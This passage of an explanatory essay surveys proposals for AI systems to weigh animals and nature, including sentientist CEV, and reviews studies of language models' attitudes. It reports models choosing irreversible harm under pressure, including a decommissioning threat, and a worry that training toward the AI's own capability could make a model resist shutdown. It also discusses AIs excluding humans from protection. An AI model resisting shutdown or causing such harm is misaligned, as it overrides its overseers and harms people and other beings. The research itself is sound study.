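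People also care about some animals more than others. Singer and Tse, in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, say that self-driving cars can identify cats, dogs and large animals but not most other animals. They blame business incentives, because hitting a dog harms the company's image and hitting a large animal harms the car and its passengers, but hitting a frog costs the company nothing.

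AI ethicists have paid little attention to animals too. Andrea Owe and Seth Baum reviewed AI ethics in 2021 and found that it gave non-humans limited and inconsistent attention, mostly in research on whether AI systems have moral status. Singer and Tse found no discussion of animals in any of 77 courses on AI or computer ethics. They found some in seven of more than 200 papers and books, and in one of 72 statements of principles, the Serbian government's. The welfare of hypothetical conscious machines came up far more often. These counts are several years old, but many of the people who wrote those courses and statements presumably cared about animals and still left them out.

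CEV could correct this oversight, because it is based on what people would want if they had thought about animals properly. Many people who learned more about slavery came to oppose it, and the same may happen with factory farms. But nobody can check this prediction in advance. If humanity's improved wishes gave no weight to fish, nothing else in CEV would protect fish. Moret therefore proposes extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings, which raises questions about fairness and legitimacy.

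Gabriel describes the same weakness in the case of future people. An AI that follows the preferences of people alive now will look after their grandchildren, but it may neglect more distant generations because people care less about them. He thinks it is better to start from the idea that future people matter in themselves. The argument applies equally to fish. Russell's machine would also have every reason to help Routley's last man cut down the trees, because his would be the only human preferences left to satisfy.

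### Does harming nature always harm people?

The American philosopher Bryan Norton gave a different reason for optimism in *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991). His convergence hypothesis is that people who value nature for human reasons will support much the same policies as people who value it in itself, if the first group considers the full range of human interests far into the future and the second holds a consistent view. For example, duck hunters and birdwatchers may both want to save a marsh. Norton's idea of human interests included more than timber and clean water. He thought people also benefit when a wild place changes what they want.

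New York City's water supply is a well-known case where protecting forests also served people. In the 1990s the city could either build a filtration plant or protect the forested hills that supplied most of its water. Estimates put the plant at $6 billion to $8 billion, plus about $300 million a year to run, and protection at $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The city chose protection without needing to decide whether the forests had intrinsic value.

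Korecki's rule against harming the biosphere relies partly on a similar idea, that harming the biosphere harms humans. For anyone who doubts that the biosphere has rights, Korecki adds a Kantian argument that if everyone damaged it, the conditions for human life would disappear, and so would moral action.

However, the thesis gives much stronger grounds for protecting the biosphere as a whole than for protecting its parts. Korecki argues that harm to the whole will eventually reach every part that depends on it, but says only that harm to one part *can* harm another. Some parts could disappear without ever affecting anyone.

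Other human-centred proposals protect nature in the same indirect way. Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, derive five values from what humanity needs to exist: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. They want to protect the environment so that future generations can live. They also sort the United Nations' development goals under the five values, and place the goals for life in the oceans and life on land under sustainable existence across generations.

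These arguments work as long as nature provides a service better or more cheaply than a machine could. Suppose an AI could build and run New York's filtration plant for $500 million. If clean water were the only concern, the plant would then be the better choice, and the city could sell the hills for housing. People would still value the forests for hiking and beauty, but the AI would have to weigh that against the value of the houses. It might decide that a large park was enough.

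Nobody can yet replace most of what the biosphere does. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona that cost about $200 million, and tried to live for two years on what its miniature ecosystems provided. The air's oxygen content fell from 21% to about 14% before the managers pumped more in. Joel Cohen and David Tilman reported in 1996 that 19 of the 25 vertebrate species had died out, along with all the pollinators.

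Failures like this give a cautious AI a strong reason to leave ecosystems alone, even if it cares only about people. But that reason, like Floridi's advice to be careful, depends on ignorance. A superintelligence that learned to run artificial ecosystems reliably could start replacing natural ones, and it would have the weakest reasons to keep the species that people use and notice least.

Farm animals do badly even without new technology. Producing chicken emits far less greenhouse gas and uses much less land per kilogram than producing beef, so a planner worried about the climate would want people to switch from beef to chicken. But it takes more than 100 chickens to replace the meat from one cow, and most of them would live in crowded sheds. The convergence hypothesis is about environmental policy, and it gives no reason to expect that policies that benefit people and forests will also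 benefit chickens.

The philosopher Katie McShane argued in 2007 that the reasons for protecting nature matter even if human-centred and nature-centred ethics recommend the same policies, because people feel differently about things they respect and things they use. Whether an AI respected nature or valued it only for its use would affect what the AI did once those policies diverged.

### A basic concern for animals

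Designers could fill some of these gaps by adding a modest concern for animals to a human-centred AI. In *AI Alignment*, Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025) argue that people should prevent harm to animals when they can do so without significant sacrifice, and therefore have strong reasons to give AI systems at least a basic concern for animal welfare. Peter Singer co-wrote the paper, but the argument doesn't rely on his principle of equal consideration. Someone who thinks a hen's pain matters a thousandth as much as a person's can still agree that it's wrong to cause that pain needlessly.

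*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) summarises Tse and colleagues' complaint that three current training methods take no account of animals: training models on human ratings of their answers, teaching them to judge their answers by written principles, and teaching them to reason about written rules before answering. Tse and colleagues expect chatbots to spread harmful attitudes and false information about animals as a result, and to have more influence as people become emotionally attached to them and learn from them. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* finds that models tend to devalue farmed animals, though its results can't show how much of this comes from human-centred training and how much from the text the models learned from.

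A basic concern for non-humans would be easy to apply in many everyday cases. If someone asks a chatbot how to get rid of mice, it can still help them do so by suggesting they block the mice's holes and advising against glue traps, which kill slowly.

Deciding which costs are significant is harder. Suppose an egg from a cage-free hen costs 5 cents more than one from a caged hen. A two-egg omelette would cost 10 cents more, which hardly anyone would call significant, but a bakery that uses 10 million eggs a year would pay $500,000 more. An AI could reasonably recommend cage-free eggs if it considered each cake separately, and caged ones if it considered the bakery's annual accounts, even though caged hens are equally badly off in both calculations.

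Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker replied in 2026 that a basic concern is sometimes not enough. Singer and Tse accept that an AI managing a chicken farm may help the chickens at first by detecting disease and injuries early. But they expect farmers to use better disease control to keep more birds in each shed. They also expect cheaper meat to increase the number of birds farmed. An AI with a basic concern for animals would report a sick bird, because this costs almost nothing, but it could still plan the more crowded shed, because giving up the extra income would be a significant cost.

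Tse and colleagues largely accepted the criticism. The abstract of their reply on PhilPeople says that they chose a basic level for pragmatic reasons, not on principle, and that the right level depends on what the AI is for. Moret's *Research* page describes the result as an "incrementalist requirement" to do more for animals as this becomes feasible and desirable. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* similarly says that full alignment with all sentient beings would mean accepting significant sacrifices in other goals, but that institutions and culture are too resistant for this to be practical soon.

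The basic rule would also become more demanding as technology improved, without anyone rewriting it. As cultivated meat gets cheaper, people give up less by sparing chickens, so the rule requires an AI to spare more of them. This is attractive, but a superintelligence might be able to prevent almost any harm with little effort. If the rule covered harm from every cause, the AI might stop hawks from killing voles. Some sentientists would welcome this, while Taylor and Rolston would see it as the end of wild nature. Designers could limit the rule to harm that people and AI systems cause, which is closer to what Tse and colleagues want to reduce. Either version would protect plants and ecosystems only when that benefits animals.

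### What developers and regulators have written

Anthropic trains its model Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In the passage that Animal Ethics quotes, it mentions the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings. Some animal advocates have complained that this is only one line, though it could matter a great deal if it shaped every answer. Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules and keeps "hard constraints" for a few especially high-stakes kinds of behaviour. The constraints in the January 2026 version covered dangers such as weapons that could cause mass casualties, and none mentioned animals. Claude therefore has to judge how much an animal's welfare counts against a user's request.

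The constitution also discusses whether Claude itself is a moral patient. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it wants neither to exaggerate this possibility nor to "dismiss it out of hand". Anthropic says that if Claude has experiences such as satisfaction or discomfort, those experiences matter to the company. Fortune calls this unusual for a technology company.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduces the company's rules for model behaviour by describing its goals for people. OpenAI wants more people to be able to use AI to solve problems and to benefit from it in areas such as health, education and work, and it doesn't want a few people to control the technology. An AI built for this purpose would protect animals mainly because its users or the public wanted it to.

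*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, states a broader aim, "human and ecological flourishing". But it explains flourishing by listing health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. None of these would help an AI judge whether a wetland is flourishing.

Governments and professional bodies have published hundreds of ethics guidelines for AI. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) report in *AI Ethics Guidelines* that few of these guidelines mention animals, and those that do vary widely.

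| Document | What it says about non-humans |
|---|---|
| OECD principles | AI should be good for "people and planet", with no mention of individual animals |
| UNESCO recommendation | The flourishing of ecosystems is a core value, and animal welfare appears in the preamble |
| IEEE guidelines for engineers | The introduction mentions consequences for animals, but the principles don't |
| Montréal Declaration | AI must permit the well-being of all sentient beings to grow |
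| EU AI Act (2024) | Environmental protection is an objective, but the act doesn't mention animals |
| EU code for general-purpose AI (2025) | "Non-human welfare" is an example of something that companies should consider when they identify risks |

The Montréal Declaration comes closest to sentientism, but it is not binding. The EU code has more practical force because companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, though they can also show this in other ways. The relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. A company that signs the code has to identify serious risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable, using criteria that it writes and justifies itself. It could therefore identify a risk to animals, judge it acceptable and release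 the model. At least one developer's safety framework already includes non-human welfare in a long list of risks to review, alongside freedom of expression and economic security.

### Would concern for all sentient beings last longer?

Some people also object that a human-centred goal might not last. *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety*, an essay its author calls initial thoughts, describes a hypothetical community of superintelligent AIs that keep redesigning themselves and their successors. According to the essay, there is no reason to expect goals imposed by people to survive so many changes, and a goal that the AIs had their own reasons to keep would have a better chance.

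The essay assumes that the AIs can communicate and mostly want to keep pursuing their goals. They would then face dangers like our own, such as new weapons or physics experiments that could destroy them all, so they would have a reason to preserve rules for cooperating. Suppose many of them are also sentient and want to keep having good experiences. If their rules protect only an important group of sentient beings, any member may lose its place when newer AIs overtake it. Each is safer under a rule that protects all sentient beings, which would also protect humans and hens.

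The reasoning resembles buying insurance, and it depends on several conditions that, according to the essay, may not hold. The AIs might not be sentient, and any that are would need to keep enough influence to defend the rule. The essay also doesn't cover the transition to superintelligence, when people may be especially vulnerable.

Even if these conditions hold, AIs that fear becoming obsolete could protect themselves with a narrower rule that covers every sentient AI but leaves out humans and other animals. People have behaved in much the same way. Most have a selfish reason to support protections for old and disabled people, because they may become old or disabled themselves, but they have no such reason to protect pigs. A possible reply is that the widest group is safest because any narrower one might shrink further, but the AIs would also decide who counts as sentient, so they could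 shrink the widest group too.

It is uncertain whether human-centred goals would disappear. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to preserve it, because a successor with a different goal would be less likely to achieve the original one. If they are right, a goal of serving people could last as well as any other, provided that the AI really had it to begin with. If goals drift instead, competition might favour AIs that devote no resources to humans or other animals.

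A goal covering all sentient beings could also survive and still be bad for people. If the AIs added up everyone's interests, those of digital minds could again outweigh humanity's because there would be so many of them. The argument doesn't extend to plants, species or ecosystems, because an AI that wants insurance for itself gains nothing from a rule that protects them.

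## Could an AI follow what all sentient beings would want?

CEV protects fish only if people, after long reflection, would want it to. In 2023 Moret therefore proposed sentientist coherent extrapolated volition (SCEV), in which the AI also works out what fish would want. The AI would aim to do whatever all present and future sentient beings would agree they wanted if they had much longer to think, in better circumstances. Designers wouldn't have to decide in advance how much happiness makes up for an hour of agony, because the AI would base the answer on what the affected beings would want.

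### From orange juice to every mind on Earth

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates extrapolation with a friend who asks you to fetch orange juice from the fridge. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you think your friend would want it if they knew what was there.

SCEV would have a superintelligence do this for every being that can feel:

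1. Designers tell the AI to include every entity with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Moret thinks this covers almost all humans and animals, and digital minds if anyone creates them.
2. The AI builds a detailed model of each mind.
3. It upgrades the models so that they know more and reason better. The beings themselves stay as they are.
4. It looks for wishes on which the upgraded models agree, and acts on those.
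5. If its actions bring new beings into existence, it adds them and starts again.

Even humans will agree on only some things. In Yudkowsky's example, nearly everyone would object if an AI tried to turn them into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* quotes his rule that "it should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence", which means a few strong objections can block a plan that many others mildly like. The rule would restrict an AI much more under SCEV, and might leave it very little it was allowed to do, because almost anything an AI does to a forest or a coastline is bad for some of the animals there.

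The inclusion rule is also hard to apply. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that nobody knows how to test for consciousness, and Moret gives no threshold. A threshold of one in a hundred might exclude nematode worms, while one in a million might include bacteria.

The capacity for pleasure or suffering may be the wrong requirement for inclusion. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers argues that a being must be conscious to matter for its own sake but need not be capable of either. SCEV would leave out a conscious machine that makes plans but never enjoys or minds anything. This is odd because SCEV works by consulting wishes, and such a machine could have them.

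### Why Moret doesn't trust human wishes alone

Moret asks readers to imagine an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose company built it, or only the wishes of men. Few people would accept such an AI. Men might well want women's interests to count equally after enough reflection, but women would be safe only if men turned out to care enough. Animals are in the same position under CEV, because it extrapolates only the wishes of humans.

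The analogy shows that depending on someone else's goodwill is risky. Nobody doubts that women have wishes an AI could extrapolate, but the analogy doesn't show that animals do. The risk also depends on what people would want after reflection, and opinions on that are shifting. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, Dickens (2026) recalls being reasonably confident a decade ago that extrapolated human values would include concern for all sentient beings, but he no longer knows what to think.

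Moret's other argument is about how bad the worst outcomes could be. An s-risk, or risk of astronomical suffering, is a risk of events that would cause vastly more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth. People might cause this by spreading wildlife to other planets, or by running detailed simulations of human history in which the simulated people and animals can feel. An AI might also build suffering into the small programs it uses to do its work, much as animals evolved to feel pain because it was useful.

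Moret gives several reasons to expect the victims to be non-human. People care less about other species than about one another, as factory farming shows. Digital minds are easy to copy. Wild animal suffering can continue on its own for millions of years, whereas suffering humans try to change their situation or stop having children. It's also harder to tell whether an insect or a program is in pain. Under SCEV, the victims would start to influence the AI as soon as they existed, and since they would be desperate to stop suffering, Moret thinks the AI would almost certainly end their suffering.

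Yudkowsky doubts that animals need to be included in CEV to be protected. CEV needn't work like a majority vote, and most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small minority that strongly objected could be enough to prevent it. This is plausible for chickens. It is less reassuring for digital minds that do useful work, or for wildlife that nature lovers want on other planets. Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that, even after reflection, 90% of humanity would want to own artificial people and be free to hurt them.

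### Ten trillion easily satisfied minds

SCEV has to include future beings, or it would neglect most of those it is meant to protect. Moret explains why it would be disastrous to include them in the obvious way, by telling the AI to satisfy everyone it expects to exist after it acts.

Suppose 10¹⁰ beings exist, and their wishes conflict so much that the AI can satisfy them only 70% on average. The AI then creates 10¹³ digital minds that want only to keep seeing a blue square. If every being has equal weight, the new minds hold 10¹³ ÷ (10¹³ + 10¹⁰), or 99.9%, of the total weight. Average satisfaction rises from 70% to 99.97%. If the AI ignores the original beings completely, the average falls only to 99.90%, so the AI will ignore them whenever their land or energy could make a few more squares.

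Moret's fix is to count only the beings that exist when a decision is made. Before creating anyone, the AI has to consult the upgraded models of the 10¹⁰ existing beings. These models understand that under SCEV any newcomers will get a say as soon as they exist, so they would have no reason to approve 10¹³ minds that would outweigh them for the sake of blue squares.

This counters the AI's own incentive to cheat, but someone else could still create the minds. Suppose a company secretly fills a data centre with 10¹³ minds, each of which wants the company's owner to govern the world. Moret's rule includes them as soon as they exist, so they too hold 99.9% of the weight.

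SCEV has two possible defences. The existing beings would want the AI to stop the company before it made the new minds, and a superintelligence might be able to. The new minds might also have different wishes if they understood why the company had made them, though a skilled designer could choose wishes that survive reflection. Neither defence helps much if the company makes the minds before anyone switches SCEV on, because no AI is yet protecting the existing population's influence, and the first calculation includes every sentient being that exists at the time.

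One could instead make new minds share their creator's weight. The company would then gain nothing, since its 10¹³ minds would together count as one person. But if a sadist created 10¹³ minds to torture them, those minds would also count as one person, and SCEV would hardly protect them. Moret's safeguard against astronomical suffering works because huge numbers of new minds get a huge say, which is also what the company exploits.

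### What would a squirrel want?

Moret admits that nobody has any idea what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would be. But he argues that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, and that the upgrades would give both species the abilities they lack.

It is easier to work out what a squirrel would want if it knew more facts than what it would want if it had heard more arguments. A squirrel heading for a baited trap would turn back if it knew what the trap did, much as the friend would accept lemonade. For arguments, Yudkowsky describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulets until a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations changes his mind. People already have such conversations, so the AI would only be continuing something they do themselves. Squirrels don't consider arguments. To give its model of a squirrel that ability, the AI would have to add language,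 abstract concepts and some way of caring about reasons, and there are many ways to add them. The upgraded squirrel might be ashamed of eating birds' eggs under one design and not under another, and that difference would come from the design rather than from the squirrel.

Philosophers have worried that a perfectly informed version of a person might find the ordinary person's life so limited that it would recommend death. A reader on Arbital suggests avoiding this by giving the improved version only the knowledge and skills that the original could gain with enough time and resources. This restriction is sensible for humans, but a squirrel could not learn moral philosophy however much time it had. If the restriction applied to squirrels too, their improved versions would gain little beyond better information about things like nuts and traps.

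An AI would have even less to start from with insects. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of the almost 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain, so detailed models may be feasible for flies long before they are for people. But the map doesn't show what a fly would think about the future of the Earth.

Moret falls back on the claim that every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. That desire would probably survive any upgrade to the being's mind, but it's closer to an interest than to a will. If an AI can extrapolate nothing more from a fly, then for most animals SCEV amounts to calculating welfare, and the AI again needs to know how much each species can feel.

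### Predators and blackmail

Yudkowsky objects to including animals partly because they might have "really damn weird preferences". He imagines the animals outvoting humanity and choosing to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. A milder worry is that wolves would vote for hunting.

Moret answers that the wishes of prey would count too. The wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any being can have, so a plan that caused astronomical suffering would face enormous opposition. This is a good reply about wolves, whose prey greatly outnumber them, but it is weaker against strange wishes that cause no agony, such as a preference among billions of insects for a warmer, wetter planet with no cities.

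The reply also assumes that the AI adds up wishes by strength. If the models bargain instead, participants with strong fears can be easy to exploit. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this problem in a scheme where a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of participants would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good world is good. Failure is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else. They would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in exchange for a promise not to harm anyone, an outcome worth 0. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point. Designing SCEV would need at least as much care, because it adds millions of species whose upgraded wishes nobody can predict.

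### Is the boundary a peace treaty?

Yudkowsky also argues that people may be wrong to think mammals matter. If mammals do matter, he says, people's extrapolated wishes will protect them anyway, but if they don't, giving them a permanent say could lock in a mistake. Moret replies that a real chance of harming someone is enough reason to take them into account. Excluding mammals could also lock in a mistake.

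Yudkowsky concedes on Arbital that this argument and the one about weird preferences prove too much, because the people who build the AI could use both to exclude the rest of humanity. He therefore relies mainly on fairness between people. He argues that developers should try not to be "jerks", and that they would be jerks if they built one group's concern for animals into the future when others don't share it. People who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them. "Everyone alive today" is also a simple boundary that rivals might agree on without fighting over who gets to rule the world.

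But CEV also includes babies and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI and can't object. Yudkowsky says that ignoring powerless living people seems jerkish, that they will experience the future, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. Two of these reasons also apply to animals: hens will experience the future, and many people would take offence if their dogs were excluded. Moret adds that decision-makers in earlier centuries would have found it natural to exclude many powerless humans, and that we would want them to have followed the best moral reasons rather than what seemed acceptable at the time.

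He dismisses simplicity because extrapolating a single person would be simpler still. That is true, but Yudkowsky values simplicity because it helps people agree, and nobody else would agree to a plan that consulted one person. Another Arbital reader gives a better answer, doubting that "everyone alive today" is such an obvious group for people to agree on. The rich may want weight in proportion to their influence, traditionalists may want to include the dead, and parents of large families may want to include future generations. Giving everyone an equal share would also take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

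Most people would probably vote against SCEV, as Moret accepts. He replies that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to have their interests represented, and that a superintelligence would affect every sentient being. This gives voters a reason to change their minds, but it doesn't entitle a handful of developers to overrule them. Similarly, election officials can't give ballots to 16-year-olds just because there is a case for lowering the voting age. Moret's *Research* page lists a paper in progress with Eze Paez and Pablo Magaña on AI alignment and public justification, which may address this problem.

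On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests guarding against a cruel majority by giving the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the AI a single yes-or-no vote on what humanity's extrapolated wishes recommend. He then asks why an AI shouldn't adopt a compromise that includes animals from the start and gives the contributors the same veto. He answers that animals don't sponsor the project and can't withdraw their support. This answer is correct if the boundary around whose wishes count is a peace treaty among those who could cause trouble, but it is irrelevant if the boundary is supposed to reflect who has something at stake.

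### Yampolskiy on identity

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2022 that CEV would in effect replace humanity. He says present humanity would find the values of its extrapolated version unacceptable, so the AI would have to replace or rewire the people who hold today's values.

Moret's main reply is that the AI upgrades only the models, so nobody has to disappear. He also thinks the distance between the two sets of values is an advantage, because it would have been a tragedy if a medieval civilisation had locked in its values. If the models did recommend improving real beings, that could happen gradually, without destroying their memories or existing abilities, and people could choose each step. Animals can't understand the choice, so for them he requires instead that the process not undermine their control over their lives.

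This answers the charge that SCEV must kill us. Moret goes too far when he adds that nobody seriously defends killing all sentient beings and replacing them with new ones. Few people want that, but a welfare maximiser might, and some of the upgraded models might be committed welfare maximisers. Yampolskiy is also right that people could end up living under values they hate. Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks building such an AI and being horrified that its plan for the future includes no glorious deaths in battle.

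### When a nearly right goal is worse

Moret calls his reasons for SCEV "pro tanto", meaning that other reasons may outweigh them. One reason against SCEV is that a goal close to what matters can fail in worse ways than a goal that ignores what matters. An AI with the goal of making paperclips has little reason to create minds, but one that values digital minds may create enormous numbers of them and then fail to recognise suffering in the strangest ones. If it made 10¹⁵ minds and misjudged one in a thousand, a trillion minds could be suffering, more than 100 times the number of people alive. Their wish to stop suffering wouldn't protect them, because the AI would have misread it.

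A sign error, which would make the AI pursue the opposite of what all sentient beings want, would be worse still. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI reported such an error in 2019. A bug had reversed the reward while they were training a language model to write text that people liked. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the training had finished.

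These dangers count against every goal that is nearly right, including CEV. How much they count depends on whether a failed attempt at SCEV would more often end up close to its goal or far from it, which nobody knows. The dangers are a reason to test how an AI detects suffering before giving it any reason to create minds.

The other danger is political. Moret thinks that pressing for SCEV could provoke a backlash if some of the people in charge strongly prefer CEV, and that this could leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried. Anima International similarly warns that emphasising animal welfare could meet resistance. Moret ends up unsure whether anyone should try to implement SCEV.

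The published debate since 2023 has mostly concerned smaller steps, such as the basic concern for animals that Moret and his co-authors defend in *AI Alignment*. The philosopher Catia Faria and Yip Fai Tse have since invited papers for a journal issue on "sentient-aligned AI", with full drafts due in March 2026.

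## Can concern for animals and nature be trained into today's models?

Nobody can try out SCEV without a superintelligence, but developers can already try to train language models to show concern for animals or nature in their answers and actions. Researchers have tested how much of this concern current models show, and a few have tried to increase it. The results depend heavily on whether the model has to give anything up to show concern.

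### Greener than the average German

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 language models 17 questions from a survey of environmental attitudes that the German government has run every two years since 1996. They compared the models' answers with those of 2,552 people surveyed in 2024. Seven questions concern feelings, such as anger that Germany is missing its climate targets, and ten concern opinions, such as whether everyone should accept a lower standard of living to help the environment. Each set gives a score from 0 to 10.

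Nineteen of the 31 models scored above the German average on both scales, and four scored below it on both. Twenty-two fell within one standard deviation of the average. A model's size and country of origin made no clear difference. The models also gave advice on heating, electricity, travel and food that could save a person up to about five tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. But most priced a tonne of carbon dioxide at 50 to 200 euros, well below the German Environment Agency's estimate of 300 euros for the damage it does.

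The attitudes also change with the user. Kunkel and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "I am a CFO" and measured how far the models' scores moved across the two scales. The average shift was 0.74 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 31 models' scores all lay between about 6 and 10, so a shift of nearly two points is large.

A high score doesn't show that a model values nature for its own sake. Many of the questions mention future generations, health or quality of life, so someone who cared only about people could agree with them. The answers fit Gaffney and colleagues' human-centred Earth alignment at least as well as they fit ecocentrism.

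### Betting on the mantis shrimp

Engineers who want a light material stronger than carbon fibre could study the club of a mantis shrimp or simulate atoms on a computer. *Bioalignment* (Northen and Wang, 2026) gave models 50 problems of this kind, each with three biological and three synthetic sources of ideas. The models estimated how likely each source was to yield something better than the best current technology. A model's score is the average probability it gave the biological sources minus the average it gave the synthetic ones.

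Ten models scored from −0.14 to +0.22, with Gemini 2.0 Flash near the bottom and Claude Opus 4.5 at the top. Northen and Wang then fine-tuned two small models by training them further on specialised texts. They trained Llama 3B on about 5.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from research papers on biological problem-solving. Its score rose by 0.132, from −0.141 to −0.009, while its results on general ability tests hardly changed. Qwen 3B's score rose by 0.054 with much less text.

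They hope that a model that treats living things as a poorly understood source of solutions will have a reason to preserve them even if other safeguards fail. This values living things for their usefulness, so it is not biocentrism. A model could rate the mantis shrimp's club very highly and have no reason to preserve mantis shrimps once it had copied the structure. Training a model to favour biology also makes its estimates worse for any problem where a synthetic approach is more promising.

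Northen and Wang acknowledge they don't know how these probabilities relate to what a model would do. Claude Opus 4.5 also helped write the prompts, which may partly explain its top score.

### Irreversible harm under pressure

In their next study, *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) looked at decisions. They further trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on a small collection of documents, including 198 World Bank project evaluations that they had adapted into stories about decisions. The collection favours outcomes that are good for people, the biosphere and the AI system's own continued capability.

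They trained three versions. The lightest used plain training on the documents. The middle one gave extra weight to words that mattered for a decision and added stories about repairing harm. The heaviest did the same with a trainable add-on of four times the rank, so training could change the model more.

Each version then faced 40 decisions at each of six levels of pressure. In 22 of the 40 decisions, one option did irreversible harm for a short-term gain and another was good for everyone. The table shows how many of these 22 harmful options each version chose.

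| Pressure on the model | Untrained | Lightest | Middle | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A performance target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One metric is all that counts | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A threat to decommission the model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An instruction to ignore side effects | 14 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum | 17 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

At maximum pressure, the untrained model chose irreversible harm in 77% of cases, while the lightest version chose it in 4.5%. Every version went ahead in 16 other cases where that was right, such as controlling crop pests, so the training had not simply taught the model to refuse.

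Northen and Wang expected the most heavily trained version to hold up best, but it held up worst of the three. Every version did worse when it could explain itself before choosing, although the versions kept the same order when ranked by their average across all pressure levels. In that format, at maximum pressure, the most lightly trained version chose harm in 7 cases and the untrained model in 20.

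The most lightly trained version again made the fewest harmful choices, and the untrained model the most, when a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) told the models to talk warmly about sustainability but base their decisions on the near-term business figure. The average rate of harmful choices rose from 25% to 97% for the untrained model, from 9% to 60% for the most heavily trained version, and from 0.4% to 7% for the most lightly trained. Northen and Wang suspect that heavy training makes a model fragile, but they haven't identified a mechanism.

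The ranking of the three trained versions is uncertain. Each result comes from a single run, and only six scenarios separate the lightest version from the heaviest at maximum pressure. When Northen and Wang updated a software library and retested the same untrained model, its average fell from 25.0% to 19.6%. That drop of 5.4 percentage points is not much smaller than the 8.2 points separating the trained versions. Running the middle version at higher numerical precision also cut its harmful choices at maximum pressure from four to one. The gap between trained and untrained models is much larger, so it is more credible.

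Northen and Wang keep human welfare among the things the model learns to value. In an extra set of 13 scenarios, they also allow no option that sacrifices humans for nature. This is a sensible precaution in training, but such scenarios can't test whether a model would make that sacrifice if given the option. The main scenarios can't show whether a model cares about more than people, because a far-sighted AI that cared only about people could also choose the option that was good for everyone.

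A separate set of 64 scenarios pits people, the biosphere and the AI against one another. In these, the lightest version made what Northen and Wang count as a harmful choice about 31% of the time, even without pressure. They haven't yet reported whose interests it gave up. This matters because the training also favours the AI's own capability, and a model that learned to do so too well might resist being switched off.

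Northen and Wang also tested 21 publicly available models, and their average rates of harmful choices ranged from 0% to 93%. The seven best models stayed at 23% or below, with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 at 0%. Northen and Wang conclude that most of the models express concern for living systems but abandon it under pressure. Their direct evidence for this mismatch is limited, because only 11 models gave a usable rating of their own concern, and six of those made choices that fell short of their rating.

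Claude models had also helped write the scenarios, which could have given other Claude models an advantage. A score of zero may mean only that the test was too easy. A model whose disposition would survive almost any pressure would get the same zero as one whose disposition would fail at the next level.

### Recognising speciesism without condemning it

Work on animals began with complaints that AI developers were neglecting them. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) pointed out that developers were trying to remove sexism and racism from their models, but not prejudice against animals.

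*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as a remark about how durable a pair of buffalo-hide boots is. On average, 17 models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but called 34% morally wrong. Whether 34% is too low depends on whether practices such as wearing leather are wrong, which people disagree about. The variation between topics is more informative than the average, because it roughly follows Western custom. The models condemned 49% of the statements about fur and 28% of those about meat.

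Other results are mixed. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, where higher means more speciesist, American adults averaged about 3.6 and seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. Yet when asked to choose between two sinking boats, the models nearly always saved one human over 100 dogs or pigs, and did so more consistently than people. This needn't be prejudice, since a person may have more years of life to lose. When asked to continue sentences about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, models complied 59% of the time, but they refused 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin.

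Jotautaitė and colleagues asked seven models whether a human or a chimpanzee should get the only dose of a medicine they both needed. If the two had equal cognitive abilities, the models had no preference. If the chimpanzee was more able, five of the models favoured the chimpanzee, whereas human respondents always favoured the human. Many sentientists would welcome the indifference between equals. But favouring the more able would be worrying in a more powerful system, because an AI that ranked lives by cognitive ability would put a superintelligence above every person. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the question may have caused the result by drawing attention to ability.

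### A bullfight and a pig in the road

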